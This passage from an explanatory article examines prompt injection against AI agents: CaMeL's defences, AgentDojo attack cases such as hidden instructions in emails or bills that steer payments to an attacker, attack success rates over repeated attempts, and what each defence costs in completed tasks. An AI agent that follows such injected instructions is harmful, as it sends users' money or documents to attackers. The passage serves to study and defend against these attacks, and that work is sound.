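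The researchers fixed this by having agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was only modest for the strongest models.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's designers tested it on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with the same lead author. *AgentDojo* simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, with 74 tools and 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. It also includes 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same area gives 629 security cases.

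In each case, AgentDojo hides the attacker's instruction in something the agent will probably read, such as an email or the bill. A program then checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo does not use a language model as the judge because the hidden instruction might influence the judge as well.

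In the original tests, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even with no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding an attack detector cut the success rate of attacks to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. These results are for 2024 models, and developers have since trained models to resist such attacks.

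CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its 2025 evaluation, according to Tallam and Miller. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks succeeded. One involved a payment in a task where the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions. CaMeL's designers had not meant it to prevent this kind of attack. The other was arguably a false alarm, because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and AgentDojo's check found the attacker's text in the quotation.

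*The LLMbda Calculus* also reran CaMeL on newer models. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. In another task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, so the attacker could still choose the tools.

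Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the rules off but saw very few successful attacks, so the result depends heavily on which attacks a test includes. Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model protects the plan, but without the rules to protect the data that moves through it, a product would still send a document to the wrong recipient.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

Companies that train models publish some attack success rates in their system cards, but a percentage means little without the number of attempts. An attacker can send the same email to a hundred employees, or keep rewriting it until one version works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

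1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. To keep it below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%. Willison makes the same point more bluntly when he calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

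Those attempts can't have been independent. If each had a 17.8% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success, and 200 would almost certainly produce one. The measured 78.6% suggests that attempts soon succeeded in some test scenarios but nearly always failed in others. Failures in Tau-bench's repeated runs were similarly concentrated in certain tasks. A company therefore can't work out its own risk from a single average.

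The setting matters a great deal too, since the same model ran Fiu, which never leaked its secret in the public email contest.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026 it said that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an outside test by the security company Gray Swan. Trajectory Labs measured a 0.09% success rate against Anthropic's latest models. That is a great improvement for one person's inbox, but a company with thousands of inboxes may face many more attempts. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 9% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts about 59%.

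### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

In a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that precautions can fully prevent them from being misled. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

To limit the damage, David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. An assistant processing a stranger's email would then have no access to tools the stranger shouldn't use. David C also suggests recording failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal them. The post also includes a warning that, without such precautions, language models could cause a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused before better defaults made such attacks rare.

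OpenAI sounds more hopeful. It labels certain features that connect to the network, including internet access in Codex, as "Elevated Risk" and says it will remove each label once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. But it also calls prompt injection a challenging research problem. The CaMeL paper, written partly by Google researchers, says that CaMeL has not solved prompt injection.

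David C and OpenAI could both turn out to be right, since David C is talking about eliminating the problem and OpenAI is talking about reducing it enough for ordinary use. Falling attack success rates support OpenAI's hope but don't refute David C, because a defense that stops nearly all known attacks may still fail against a new one. The practical disagreement is over how much risk is acceptable, and that should be less for an assistant that can trade shares than for one that suggests recipes.

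### What each limit costs

Ma and colleagues measured how many tasks agents could still complete with each of ten defences when nobody was attacking. The table gives results for six of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard and ProtectAI | Filter what the agent reads | Fell by a quarter to a half on every model |
| DRIFT | Holds the agent to a plan based on the request, with a model judging conflicts | Fell from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
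| Progent | Allows only the tool calls that the request seems to need | Fell by up to 7 percentage points |
| ROPE | Allows sensitive inputs only if they trace back to the user | Fell by up to 7 percentage points |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance and tracks untrusted data | Fell the most of any defence on four of five models |

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, so its users gain protection in exchange for the lost usefulness. The two filters protected less than CaMeL, and they also made the agent much less useful because they removed harmless text it needed. The results for Progent and ROPE suggest that a restriction can offer useful protection with a much smaller loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, covers a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately keep agents from solving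 arbitrary tasks in exchange for security.

Besides completing fewer tasks, CaMeL needs someone to write rules for each tool and keep them up to date, which Tallam and Miller expect to become unwieldy in a company with hundreds of tools. The reader also adds delay. At the speeds they quote for GPT-4, checking ten emails one by one could take more than ten seconds, though newer models may be faster. When a rule is inconclusive, CaMeL asks the user, which brings back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them.

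Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for more dangerous actions. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need the full set of rules plus stronger approval. This would mean fewer confirmation prompts, but someone still has to decide which actions are dangerous, and reading a friend's old messages would probably count as safe.

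A lawyer who wants a summary of uploaded contracts loses very little in Lockdown Mode. Someone who needs today's news loses live pages, and therefore some of the accuracy that search adds on recent facts. Someone who wants ChatGPT to shop or manage a personal mailbox loses most of the reason for connecting it. OpenAI's view that most people don't need the mode is reasonable for everyday chats, but less so when ordinary users give ChatGPT access to their health records, bank accounts and private messages, as OpenAI now allows.

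Restrictions are hardest to apply to open-ended requests. Ma and colleagues compared these requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a given web address, with precise ones, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the open-ended tasks, against 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds. Software can't set a plan in advance if the plan is on an untrusted web page. The user could read the list first and request each item separately, which is safer but leaves less for the assistant to do.
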